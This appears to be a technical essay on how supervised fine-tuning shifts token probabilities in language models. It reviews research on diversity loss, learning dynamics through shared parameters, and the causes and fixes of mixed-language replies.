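Even a small remaining probability on wrong-language tokens matters, because 0.1% per token puts at least one in about 39% of 500-token replies. Lowering that to about 0.5% of replies requires cutting the probability per token to 0.001%, which in the two-token case takes about 50,000 steps instead of 500. The problem is hard to notice in the training loss, because a remaining probability of 0.1% adds only 0.001 to the loss at each position.

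The push also acts directly only after prefixes in the training data, which for clean Korean examples are clean Korean text. But changes at one prefix also affect others through the network's shared parameters, and Ren and Sutherland's analysis includes a separate factor for the strength of this effect. A token-level penalty also acts directly only after training prefixes, which is why Welleck and colleagues also built a sequence-level version.

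Research on rare words shows that the built-in push can have large effects over a long training run. A model usually computes each logit as the dot product of a hidden state, which represents the prefix, and the token's embedding. Whenever a token is not the target, gradient descent moves its embedding away from the current hidden state by an amount proportional to the token's probability. Updates from when a common word is the target counteract this movement, but a rare word gets very few such updates and an unused token gets none.

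*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarises earlier work by Biś and colleagues, who found that the embeddings of rare and unused tokens drift together in one consistent direction and traced this drift to the softmax in the cross-entropy loss. The drift makes the embeddings more alike, which, according to *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), makes it harder for a model to learn how words relate in meaning.

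This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cross-entropy doesn't affect non-target tokens, since it changes the logits even of tokens that never appear as a target. But the evidence comes from training on large bodies of text. Fine-tuning is much shorter, and a foreign word that starts with a tiny probability receives only a tiny gradient at each position.

### When SFT suppresses good alternatives

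Many researchers complain that SFT suppresses too many reasonable alternatives. If the missing-penalty account were the whole story, SFT would tend to leave too many in place. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that gave "of" and "by" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word after "we multiply both sides" in a worked solution. The training example happens to have "of", so SFT pushes down "by" with a force of 0.5, far more than it would apply to an absurd word. Li and colleagues make the same complaint with the sentence "I like coffee", where training on "coffee" also lowers the probability of "tea".

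Li and colleagues identify two faults in cross-entropy. It takes probability from every competing token, regardless of merit, and it continues until the target has all the probability. In its simplest form, their remedy, GEM, lowers only the model's most probable token and stops once that token is the target. The version they use in practice changes the downward push on each competitor from pⱼ to qⱼ, where q is the model's own distribution at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 1, this would be ordinary SFT. At their setting of 0.7, the push on unlikely tokens shrinks most.

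When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, the average entropy of its outputs, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, the cross-entropy model solved 75.5% and the GEM model 82.5%. Without repeated sampling, both solved about 33%. GEM also reduced the loss of earlier abilities, with scores on six general tests falling by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for cross-entropy.

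Later comparisons are less favourable to GEM. Wang and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy on three open-weight models trained on UltraFeedback, and on one of those models trained on a mixture of datasets. GEM's average score was slightly higher in two of these four comparisons and about one point lower in the other two. When they fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with cross-entropy, between 3.7% and 13.3% of the competing tokens that originally had a probability of at least 5% fell below 0.1%. Some plausible alternatives were therefore effectively eliminated, but the great majority survived.

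Their explanation for the damage is also open to doubt. They argue that cross-entropy can preserve a model's accuracy on a single attempt while making other routes to a solution harder to reach. But when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the mixed data, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 69.5% to 51.6% on single attempts and only from 89.4% to 85.8% with sixteen. The model could still reach most of the solutions, but it produced them much less reliably. Their own method, which lets the target's probability rise freely while preserving the original relative probabilities of the alternatives, scored 64.2% on single attempts and 89.2% with sixteen.

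The choice of examples affects diversity at least as much as the loss function does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open-weight Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity. Further SFT of that model on examples from many more sources restored some of the diversity, leaving the resulting model 38% below the pretrained one.

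Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained Olmo model answered 56% correctly at the first attempt, and the model after SFT on reasoning examples answered 92%. With 16 attempts, all the Olmo models Karouzos and colleagues tested solved between 94% and 97%. The pretrained model could already produce the right answers, and SFT reduced how often it produced wrong ones instead. SFT did this without any explicit negative signal, which is direct evidence that training on good examples can suppress wrong outputs on a large scale.

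The loss of diversity is not inevitable, and the gradient shows why. If the same prefix appears many times in the data with different continuations, the average derivative for token j is

pⱼ − fⱼ

where fⱼ is the share of examples that continue with j. The push stops when the model's probability matches that share. If 30% of the examples used the Korean synonym, training would raise it from 0.25 towards 0.30. Cross-entropy drives every alternative towards zero only when the data show a single continuation, which is the usual case in SFT because long prefixes rarely recur.

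Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested the case where many answers to one question are available. They measured diversity by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, and proved that the model's probability differs from the data's by at most the square root of the model's excess cross-entropy. They then fine-tuned four small models on responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from human respondents. With enough data, the ratio for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models began with too little variety and others with too much, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

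The same formula applies to mixed-language replies. If English words never appear at a given point in the examples, their share is zero, and training keeps pushing them down for as long as it runs. But SFT will also preserve any language mixing the examples contain.

GEM would be a poor fix for this fault. In the four-token example, the Korean target is already the most probable word, so the simplest version would do nothing and leave the wrong-language words with 15% of the probability. At the practical setting of 0.7, the downward push on the synonym falls from 0.25 to 0.21, while the push on the English word falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and on the Chinese word from 0.05 to 0.02. The push weakens most, in proportion, on unlikely tokens, which usually include the wrong-language words. *SED-SFT* (2026) encourages diversity only where several continuations are plausible, on the ground that preserving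 it elsewhere is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy. However, the number of plausible continuations does not show which of them are in the right language.

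## The view that training on a good response also raises similar bad ones

The softmax argument is about how a training step changes the logits after one prefix in the training data, assuming those logits can move freely. In a real network, the same parameters compute the logits after every prefix, so a step that makes the right token more probable after one prefix also changes predictions after prefixes that never appear in the training data.

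Ren and Sutherland base their account of fine-tuning on this side effect. They agree that SFT lowers the probability of competing responses. But they argue that it also raises the probability of responses the model treats as similar to the one it is learning, including worse ones, and that this second effect can be stronger early in training.

### How one update changes other predictions

Suppose the model takes one small gradient step on an input u, such as a prefix or an image. Ren and Sutherland ask how its prediction for another input, o, changes. For a small step, the answer is approximately

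change in log p( · | o) = −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

where η is the learning rate and the left side has one entry for every possible output. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

G is the residual, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at u. The softmax argument relies on this term, which shrinks as the model learns the example.

K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how that push on u affects the prediction for o. For each input, every logit has a sensitivity to each parameter, which is how much the logit would move if the parameter changed slightly. K combines these sensitivities for the two inputs. It is large when both predictions depend on the same parameters in similar ways. If K is zero, the step on u leaves the prediction for o unchanged. K therefore measures how similar the two inputs are to the network, which may not match a human reader's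 judgement.

A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from each logit's change. For example, if every logit rises by 2, no probability changes.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small classifier of handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the label "4" becomes more probable for other images of 4s. It also becomes more probable for images of 9s, which look similar, but hardly changes for images of 0s. Steps on 9s likewise raise the probability of the label "9" for images of 4s, so partway through training the classifier gives "9" extra probability on a 4. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) adds that this confusion fades near the end of training.

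The same formula works for text because, under teacher forcing, each token is a separate prediction from a known prefix. The change at one position of another response is the sum of the effects of all the positions in the training response.

### What rose and what fell

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two small Qwen1.5 models on the chosen responses from 5,000 examples in Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of various other responses to 500 of the training prompts.

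One of these prompts is a conversation about getting the smell of cigarettes out of a room. The chosen response asks the user what happened, and the rejected one offers more help if the user describes the situation. The other scored responses include paraphrases written by ChatGPT, a reply from a different conversation about upcoming games, a sentence about a purple cat dancing at night, and the words of the chosen response in random order.

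| Response scored after the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen response | rises throughout |
| Rejected response | rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT paraphrases of the chosen response | rise slightly, then fall |
| Good reply to a prompt outside the training set | rises slightly, then falls |
| Random English sentence | rises slightly, then falls |
| Good reply to another training prompt | rises throughout, but more slowly |
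| Random strings of words | fall throughout |

Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise and fall to the shrinking residual. Early in training, the model predicts the chosen responses poorly, so each step is large and pulls similar responses up strongly. As the model learns the chosen responses, this pull weakens until the downward push outweighs it.

The random English sentences also gain probability for a while, though a sentence about a dancing cat is useless as advice on cigarette smoke. They have little in common with the training responses except that they are ordinary English, so an early rise in a rejected response's probability is weak evidence that the model is learning that response's faults. Many rejected responses, including the one in the cigarette example, are also reasonable replies that annotators liked less than the alternative.

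The timing also fits the account. The probability of good replies to prompts outside the training set generally started to fall later than that of random sentences. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to style, since the replies are conversational, like the training responses, while the random sentences are mostly descriptive.

A more direct test was to train a Pythia model on the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones. In the usual set-up, paraphrases of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than the model's own original replies, but paraphrases of the rejected responses did not. After the swap, the paraphrases of the rejected responses lost probability more slowly instead, though only slightly.

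The pull therefore doesn't depend on which response is better. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the same decomposition to study forgetting and proves that one-step influence is symmetric. If a training step on a good response raises a bad one, an equal step on the bad response would raise the good one by the same amount.

Ren and Sutherland found that training on one text written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT texts, even when their meanings were unrelated. They suggest that the texts may share idioms and phrases that ChatGPT uses often.

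### Answers to other questions

When Ren and Sutherland paired a prompt with a good reply to a different training prompt, the probability of that reply kept rising during training. Training on the prompt's own example raises it, and so does training on the example that contains the reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

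Ren illustrates the idea with a model that tries to import "fscore", a function that doesn't exist, from a Python library. The name may come from online discussions of a statistic called the F1 score. The misleading text in this case comes from the pretraining data, so the example doesn't show that SFT causes the problem. Ren calls the explanation hypothetical.

The experiment gives only indirect support. On Anthropic-HH, the average log-probability of the misplaced replies stayed below −100, so a model would almost never produce a typical one in full. It could still produce a misplaced phrase, but Ren and Sutherland did not count such phrases in the models' output.

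### Where the downward push comes from

Ren and Sutherland say other responses become less likely because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. That constraint is real, but it has almost no effect at the level of whole responses. In one of their comparisons, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90. A response that makes this gain lowers the combined probability of all the others by only about 10⁻³⁹. The decrease must come from individual tokens, where the correct token can gain 10 or 20 percentage points and the other tokens together lose the same amount.

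Their explanation for the random word strings also needs correction. They expected K to be very small for these strings, leaving only the push, but their formula also multiplies the push by K, so a K of zero would mean no change at all. Their own estimates suggest that training on ordinary text has a strong negative effect on random strings, especially late in training.

A more consistent explanation is that the shared parameters spread decreases in probability to other prefixes as well as increases. When SFT makes sensible continuations more probable after the training prefixes, it can also make them more probable after prefixes that never occur in the examples, which lowers the probability of words that make no sense there.

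No one has yet measured K directly in these language models. Computing it would take too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland derived a lower bound from the changes in log-probability. Because the bound comes from those changes, it isn't independent evidence that similarity caused them. For the digit classifier, they computed K directly and found that the ranking of which digits affect one another most was fairly stable after the first 30 or so of 1,000 passes through the data.

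### A wrong answer that gains probability while its error loses it

SFT can make a wrong response more probable even though every competing token loses probability at the positions it trains on. It lowers the probability of the first token where the wrong response differs from the correct one, but it never trains on the prefixes that contain that token, so the rest of the wrong response can become more probable.

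Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the example response has two tokens, "Canberra" and the end marker. Before training, the model starts its reply with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "Sydney" 30% of the time and "The" 20% of the time. After either city, it stops only 10% of the time and otherwise adds a comma and keeps writing, as a pretrained model might.

SFT trains the model to begin with "Canberra" and to stop after "Canberra". It never shows the model a reply that begins with "Sydney". But suppose that, because of shared parameters, each change to the logits after "Canberra" causes a change half as large after "Sydney". With gradient steps of size 1, the probabilities are:

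| Steps | Reply starts with "Sydney" | Reply stops after "Sydney" | Whole reply is "Sydney" | Whole reply is "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 21.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 33.2% | 4.2% | 53.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 48.7% | 3.1% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 58.6% | 2.0% | 88.8% |

The probability of starting with the wrong city falls at every step. But the complete response "Sydney" becomes 40% more probable over the first two steps, because the model is also learning to give short answers. After that, the fall in the first token's probability outweighs the rise in the second's. If the two prefixes shared no parameters, the probability of the wrong response would fall from the start, to 1.8% after one step and 1.3% after two.

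After two steps of SFT, a user would see replies that start with "Sydney" less than half as often as before. A researcher who tracked only the stored response "Sydney" over those steps might instead conclude that SFT was teaching the model a wrong answer. The stored response doesn't represent the longer replies that previously made up most of those starting with "Sydney".

The example has no explicit negative signal, yet it also reproduces the rise and fall in Ren and Sutherland's experiment. Real responses have many more tokens after the first difference, so training can raise the probabilities of more tokens through the shared parameters.

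### Rereading the joint rise

In their pilot, Hong and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both became more likely, and took this as a sign that SFT has no mechanism for penalising bad responses. According to Ren and Sutherland, both should be expected to rise early in training, even though the softmax pushes down competing tokens at every trained position. Both groups used the same preference data, Anthropic-HH.

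With a strong ORPO penalty, the probability of rejected responses falls. This shows that an explicit penalty can outweigh SFT's tendency to raise that probability, but not that ordinary SFT does nothing to lower it.

Training for longer can help separate the two explanations. If nothing pushes rejected responses down, their probability should level off or keep rising as the model fits the chosen responses more closely. Ren and Sutherland found that it eventually fell. But their models went through the same 5,000 examples several times, and developers who stop training earlier may release a model that still gives rejected responses a higher probability than it did before SFT. The softmax pushes down bad tokens in such a model too, but the model may still only weakly prefer the chosen response to the rejected one.

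Unrelated replies and random word strings are useful controls. If fluent but unrelated replies gain about as much probability as rejected ones, the model is probably learning a general style. Random word strings steadily lose probability during training, which is hard to explain if SFT only raises probabilities.

The most direct test would score each token separately. Researchers could take pairs of responses that share an opening, record the probability of the wrong token where they first differ, and report the later tokens on their own. If the probability of that wrong token did not fall, this would support the missing-penalty account. If only the later tokens became more likely, shared parameters would be the better explanation.

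*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It considers only the first token of the reply because whole sequences are harder to analyse. The prefix there is just the prompt, so none of the complications in the Sydney example arise.

This account may also explain why wrong answers rose in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment but fell slightly on Hamdan and Yuret's science questions. Wrong and correct solutions to a mathematics problem often share wording and many valid steps, so a strong pull would be unsurprising. The short science answers leave few later tokens to pull up. Neither study measured K, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

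### An English reply to a Korean prompt

All of Ren and Sutherland's probes were in English, so what their account implies for language confusion is an inference. A simplified formula from Ren's thesis makes that inference more precise. He derived it to study GRPO, but it estimates how learning any one token affects another. Suppose SFT trains token u after prefix U. The log-probability of token v after prefix V then changes by approximately

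η × s × [ match − p(v | U) − p(u | V) + overlap ]

Here s measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two prefixes are. "Match" is 1 if u and v are the same token and 0 otherwise. "Overlap" is the chance that two tokens, one sampled after each prefix, are the same.

Consider a model learning to answer a Korean prompt in Korean. At the start of the reply, U and V are both just the prompt. Suppose the Korean target has a probability of 0.40, an English opening word has 0.05, and the overlap is 0.20. The bracket for the English word is 0 − 0.05 − 0.40 + 0.20 = −0.25, so English openings become less probable.

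Later in an English reply, the prefix contains English text that never appears in the Korean examples. An English word is very unlikely after the Korean training prefixes, the Korean target is very unlikely after the English prefix, and the two predictions barely overlap. Every term in the bracket is therefore close to zero, so learning the Korean word hardly affects the English one.

But tokens that both languages use, such as digits, list numbers and the end marker, become more probable in the English reply too. If such a token has a probability of 0.3 after each prefix and the overlap is 0.15, the bracket is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.55.

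The formula therefore predicts that SFT on Korean examples makes the model less likely to start in English but does little to make it switch back to Korean once it has written a passage of English. The log-probability of a complete English reply could rise or fall, depending on whether the drop at the opening outweighs the gain from shared tokens such as list numbers.

The case is different when a Korean sentence contains a single stray English word. The prefix before that word looks much like the training data, so the word should become less likely there. Once the word has appeared, the prefix is still mostly Korean, so Korean continuations should become more likely.

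The prediction changes if the training set also contains English examples. Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of replies to other training prompts kept rising even when those replies followed the wrong prompt. By the same reasoning, training on English replies to English prompts could make English replies to Korean prompts more likely, particularly if the model represents the two prompts similarly. The Korean examples would counteract this, but the outcome would depend on the mix of data and on how well the model distinguishes Korean prompts from English ones.

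These predictions depend on a simplification that may fail in multilingual models. The formula treats the similarity between two prefixes as a single number, but K can also redirect a push from one token to another. If the network uses many of the same parameters for a Korean word and its English translation, learning the Korean word could also raise the English one. Ren lists this as a limitation of his work, which mostly considers the size of K and ignores its direction. He also warns that the analysis becomes less reliable when training substantially changes a model's internal representations.

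*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the decomposition to models that process images, but it focuses on preference training and doesn't settle the question for languages. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on Korean replies and measure the probability of English at the start of a reply, after a single inserted English word, and after a full English sentence.

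## The view that data, context and sampling explain mixed-language replies

Many researchers who study language confusion attribute it to data, context and sampling rather than to what a training step does to probabilities. Developers train models mostly on English, a prompt can make the wrong language more likely, and random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. If these factors explain the fault, developers should change the data before they change the loss. The best evidence for this view is that models with the same loss function differ widely in how often they mix languages.

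### The first benchmark and English-centred tuning

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language. Most prompts are short, but one cross-lingual set has complex requests with a median length of 159 words. They left out requests for code, lists or one-word answers, which automatic language detectors handle badly, and cut each reply off at 100 tokens.

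The table gives line-level pass rates (LPR), as percentages of replies.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

The Llama models did far worse on monolingual prompts after instruction tuning. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 94.8% to 46.0%, and its score on Korean prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Llama 2's score fell from 97.5% to 48.3%. Cohere's models improved, with Command R rising from 86.3% to 98.6%. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that Meta's instruction tuning had focused too heavily on English.

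The comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned models is imperfect. A pretrained model can pass by continuing in the user's language without answering the question, and Command R's pretrained version often translated the prompt instead of answering it. Meta's instruction tuning included preference training as well as SFT, so the drop isn't due to SFT alone. However, this means the Llama models had received explicit negative signals and still replied to Korean prompts in English.

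### The same loss with different data

To isolate the effect of the data, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the pretrained Command R. They used only English examples for SFT on the first. For the second, they used a mixture that was still 90% English, with the rest in other languages, mostly machine-translated. They then preference-tuned the first on English data and the second on half-multilingual data.

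The word-level pass rate (WPR) in the table covers six languages in non-Latin scripts and is calculated only from replies that passed the line check. The last column shows the product of the two rates for each of these languages, which is the share of replies with no detected error of either kind.

| Version of Command R | LPR | WPR | No detected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 86.2 | 98.7 | 87 |
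| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 64 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 57 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 94 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 93 |

English SFT made the model worse at replying in the right language and multilingual SFT made it much better, although both minimised the same loss. On Arabic prompts, the LPR was 54.1% after English SFT and 99.7% after multilingual SFT. Replacing a tenth of the examples caused this difference, which is hard to reconcile with the loss function being the main reason whole replies come out in the wrong language.

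Stray words, however, became more common after multilingual SFT, which lowered the WPR from 98.7% to 95.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from Japanese, which fell from 100% to 86.6%, and Chinese, which fell from 99.4% to 91.6%. Both languages scored about the same after English SFT, so the added examples did not help them. One possible reason is that the machine-translated replies contained leftover English words, which SFT would have taught the model to keep. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CC-TUNING*, found a related problem with a method that adds deliberately mixed-language examples to SFT. The model's replies could drift away from the language of the prompt, so they left the method out of their text-generation results.

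Results from preference tuning directly challenge the claim that negative signals prevent language mixing. Preference tuning trains on rejected responses, yet after multilingual SFT it raised the LPR by only 0.6 points and lowered the WPR by 2.1 points, with Russian falling from 99.0% to 91.8% and Korean from 97.9% to 93.0%. It did more harm after English SFT, reducing the share of replies with no detected error from 64% to 57%.

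This rules out the broad claim that any explicit penalty on bad responses will reduce mixing, but not the narrower claim that penalizing wrong-language replies will. Ordinary preference pairs rank replies by overall quality, so the rejected reply is often in the right language, and making it less probable doesn't discourage stray English words. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, however, the rejected reply is the one in the wrong language. Preference tuning also helped with explicit instructions such as "Reply in French", raising the cross-lingual LPR from 78.2% to 89.4% after multilingual SFT and from 78.3% to 85.7% after English SFT.

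Marchisio and colleagues suggest that preference tuning lowers the probability of tokens it trains on, such as common English words, making rare tokens relatively more probable. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own measure, which counts English dictionary words as the errors for these six languages. Making common English words less probable should reduce those errors.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

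The pretrained Command R could also avoid mixing without further training. Marchisio and colleagues put five question-and-answer pairs before each prompt, none in the language required for the reply. The monolingual LPR rose to 99.0% and the WPR to 100%, better than after any fine-tuning run. On cross-lingual prompts, the LPR rose from 1.1% to 95.0%. Since no parameters changed, the pretrained model must already have been able to write in the right language, and the examples made it use that ability.

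Examples can also lower the LPR. A single example in another language, placed earlier in the conversation, lowered the finished Command R's monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3% overall, and from 99.5% to 5.5% on English prompts. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, ran the same benchmark on six small models with four examples per prompt and found that the effect of the examples' language varied considerably between models.

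Other foreign text in the prompt can have the same effect. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) added a distracting passage in Hindi to factual questions, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 58% of its replies in the Hindi script. Of 148 such replies to questions the model had answered correctly without the passage, 120 were still correct. The other models tested instead declined to answer more often.

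The form of the request matters too. Command R had a cross-lingual LPR of about 86% when the language instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but only 69% when it was part of a longer request, such as "Write an essay in Korean". The rate was 39% on the complex prompts, compared with 90% on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear link with prompt length, so they attribute the difference to complexity.

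These results are compatible with the softmax account, because SFT lowers the probability of competing tokens after the prefixes in its examples, and a prompt with a Hindi passage in the middle is a very different prefix. But the results also show that the loss function alone does not determine how often a model mixes languages.

### Where a reply switches language

Most chat systems sample from only part of the vocabulary. In nucleus sampling, the software draws from the nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.75. After most prefixes, a few more likely tokens fill the nucleus and exclude a wrong-language token with little probability. That token can enter the nucleus when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

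Marchisio and colleagues looked for this pattern in Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts, which covered 1,500 token positions. Five replies contained English, with nine positions where a switch began. At one of these positions, the English word "called" was the third most probable token and had a 22% chance of being drawn.

| | Where a switch began | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens in the nucleus | 3.56 | 1.61 |
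| Average entropy | 1.23 | 0.36 |

The model was otherwise no more uncertain in replies that contained English than in those that didn't. The risk of switching to English seems to lie at positions where the model has several plausible next tokens and none is clearly the most likely. Marchisio and colleagues suspect that some non-English tokens appear too rarely in pretraining for the model to give them a reliable probability, so an English word can be sampled instead.

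Nine positions from one model in one language are weak evidence, and part of the difference in nucleus size follows from how sampling works. Sampling can pick the second or third most likely token only where the nucleus holds at least two or three tokens, so the positions where it did will have larger nuclei on average, whatever caused the switch in language.

Temperature provides a more direct test, since raising it flattens every distribution. For Command R on monolingual prompts, the WPR was 97.2% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1.0. (The paper's text gives 83.5% for the last figure, but its scores for the six languages average 86.5%.) The WPR for Japanese and Chinese fell to about 75%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can therefore multiply the number of replies with stray English words almost fivefold without changing the model.

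Whole lines in the wrong language are affected much less. The monolingual LPR fell only from 98.8% to 96.8% over the same range, and the cross-lingual LPR barely changed between 0 and 0.7. Increasing the number of partial continuations in beam search from one to ten lowered the cross-lingual LPR from 74.1% to 68.4%, although stray words became rarer. Beam search is better at finding probable text, so for the additional wrong-language replies, the model itself gave the wrong language a high probability, and chance in sampling had little effect.

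*Language Confusion Gate* supports this limit on the sampling explanation. In its tests, the wrong-language token was often the most probable one where the language switched, so removing randomness from sampling could not help much. With greedy decoding, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations that contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### Why the wrong language ranks so high

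If the wrong token is often the first choice, something in the trained model must cause this. *Language Confusion Gate* points to the last step of the computation, the dot product of the hidden state and each token's embedding vector. The resulting logit is the length of the hidden state times the length of the token's vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The hidden state is the same for every token, so a token can get a high logit either because its vector's direction is close to that of the hidden state or because its vector is long.

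Suppose the hidden state has length 10. A Hebrew token's vector has length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50 with the hidden state, so its logit is 5.0. A Chinese token's vector has a lower cosine, 0.45, but a length of 1.3, so its logit is 5.85. The softmax then makes the Chinese token 2.3 times as probable as the Hebrew one.

If vector length didn't depend on language, 5% of the tokens in each group of languages would have vectors among the longest 5%. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% for tokens in Latin script and 0.14% for the rest, which include Hebrew, Arabic and Thai. In one example from the same model, dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removed the wrong-language candidates from the top ten. The researchers add that differences in vector length can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, whose tokens both have long vectors,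 or between two languages whose tokens both have short ones.

They used the finding to build a gate, a small network that uses the model's hidden state to predict which scripts may come next. The gate blocks any token from another script that could otherwise be drawn. They trained it on the model's own top predictions after correcting for vector length, and left the language model unchanged. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Latin characters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, with no loss of translation quality. Without the length correction, the Latin figure fell only to 6.2%. The gate also blocks some legitimate English. In translations where English terms could be appropriate, the share of outputs containing Latin characters fell from 46% to 26%, compared with 38% in the human references.

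The gate's success suggests that the hidden state usually contains enough information to identify the right language. But the vector lengths result from training with cross-entropy on unbalanced data, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss as cleanly as the Command R experiment does.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with a tool that converts the model's internal state after each layer into token predictions. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated regardless of which language the model was about to write. Tokens of the right language overtook English in the last few layers when the reply stayed in that language, but not just before a switch. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language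 steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, likewise found that languages separate most sharply in the final layers of two small models.

To test whether those layers cause the fault, Nie and colleagues compared the model with a version tuned on multilingual instructions. They picked the 100 neurons whose contribution to the wrong token shrank most after tuning and set them to zero in the original model. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, and scores on two tests of language understanding fell by at most 1.5 points. This is causal evidence that a few late components matter. But the paper's claim that the edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages is too strong. The tuned version produced 98% of lines in the right language, and only three of the 14 non-English languages came within five points of it after the edit. Korean reached 40%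 with the edit, compared with 100% with tuning.

An English-centred model therefore defaults to English, and something must override that default each time it writes in another language. This explains why the model's language errors are mostly switches into English. It also explains why fine-tuning data matters, since only examples in other languages train the override.

### When the model continues its own mistakes

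Once a model has written a token in the wrong language, that token becomes part of the prefix. Teacher forcing on clean examples doesn't train the model to recover from such a prefix, so it follows the patterns it learned in pretraining, where English text usually continues in English.

Suppose a model writing Korean has a 0.1% chance of switching to English at each token. If it has a 50% chance of switching back after each English token, English will make up about 0.2% of a long text. If that chance is only 1%, English will make up about 9%. A reply is equally likely to contain a switch in both cases, but the typical error is a word or two in the first case and a long passage in the second. Clean examples directly train only the chance of leaving Korean.

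The closest experimental evidence comes from Nie and colleagues. In each reply that switched language, they replaced the first wrong token with the one the multilingual version would have written there. This raised the LPR from 36.5% to 68.9% overall, from 33% to 71% in Arabic and from 34% to 86% in Italian. Overall, replacing one token fixed about half of the failed replies. The rest still failed, presumably because the model switched again later. The new token came from a better-trained model, so some of the gain may be due to its wording as well as its language, but the result shows that one early token can affect much of a reply.

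This mismatch comes from the training procedure, not from cross-entropy itself. Penalizing English words after clean Korean prefixes would not remove it. Training on the model's own text would address it, with or without a penalty.

### How often recent models mix languages

The Llama scores from 2024 are now out of date. The monolingual LPR had already risen from 46.0% to 99.0% with Llama 3.1. *Language Confusion Gate* later tested commercial models on translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using sentences whose human translations contain no Latin letters. The table gives the percentage of translations with at least one stray character.

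| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These models date from 2025, and single sentences give them few chances to mix languages. Small open-weight models do worse. Choo and colleagues ran four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When they ignored English words, 3.9% of monolingual replies and 6.3% of cross-lingual ones contained a word in the wrong language. Counting English words as errors raised the figures to 16.5% and 56.1%.

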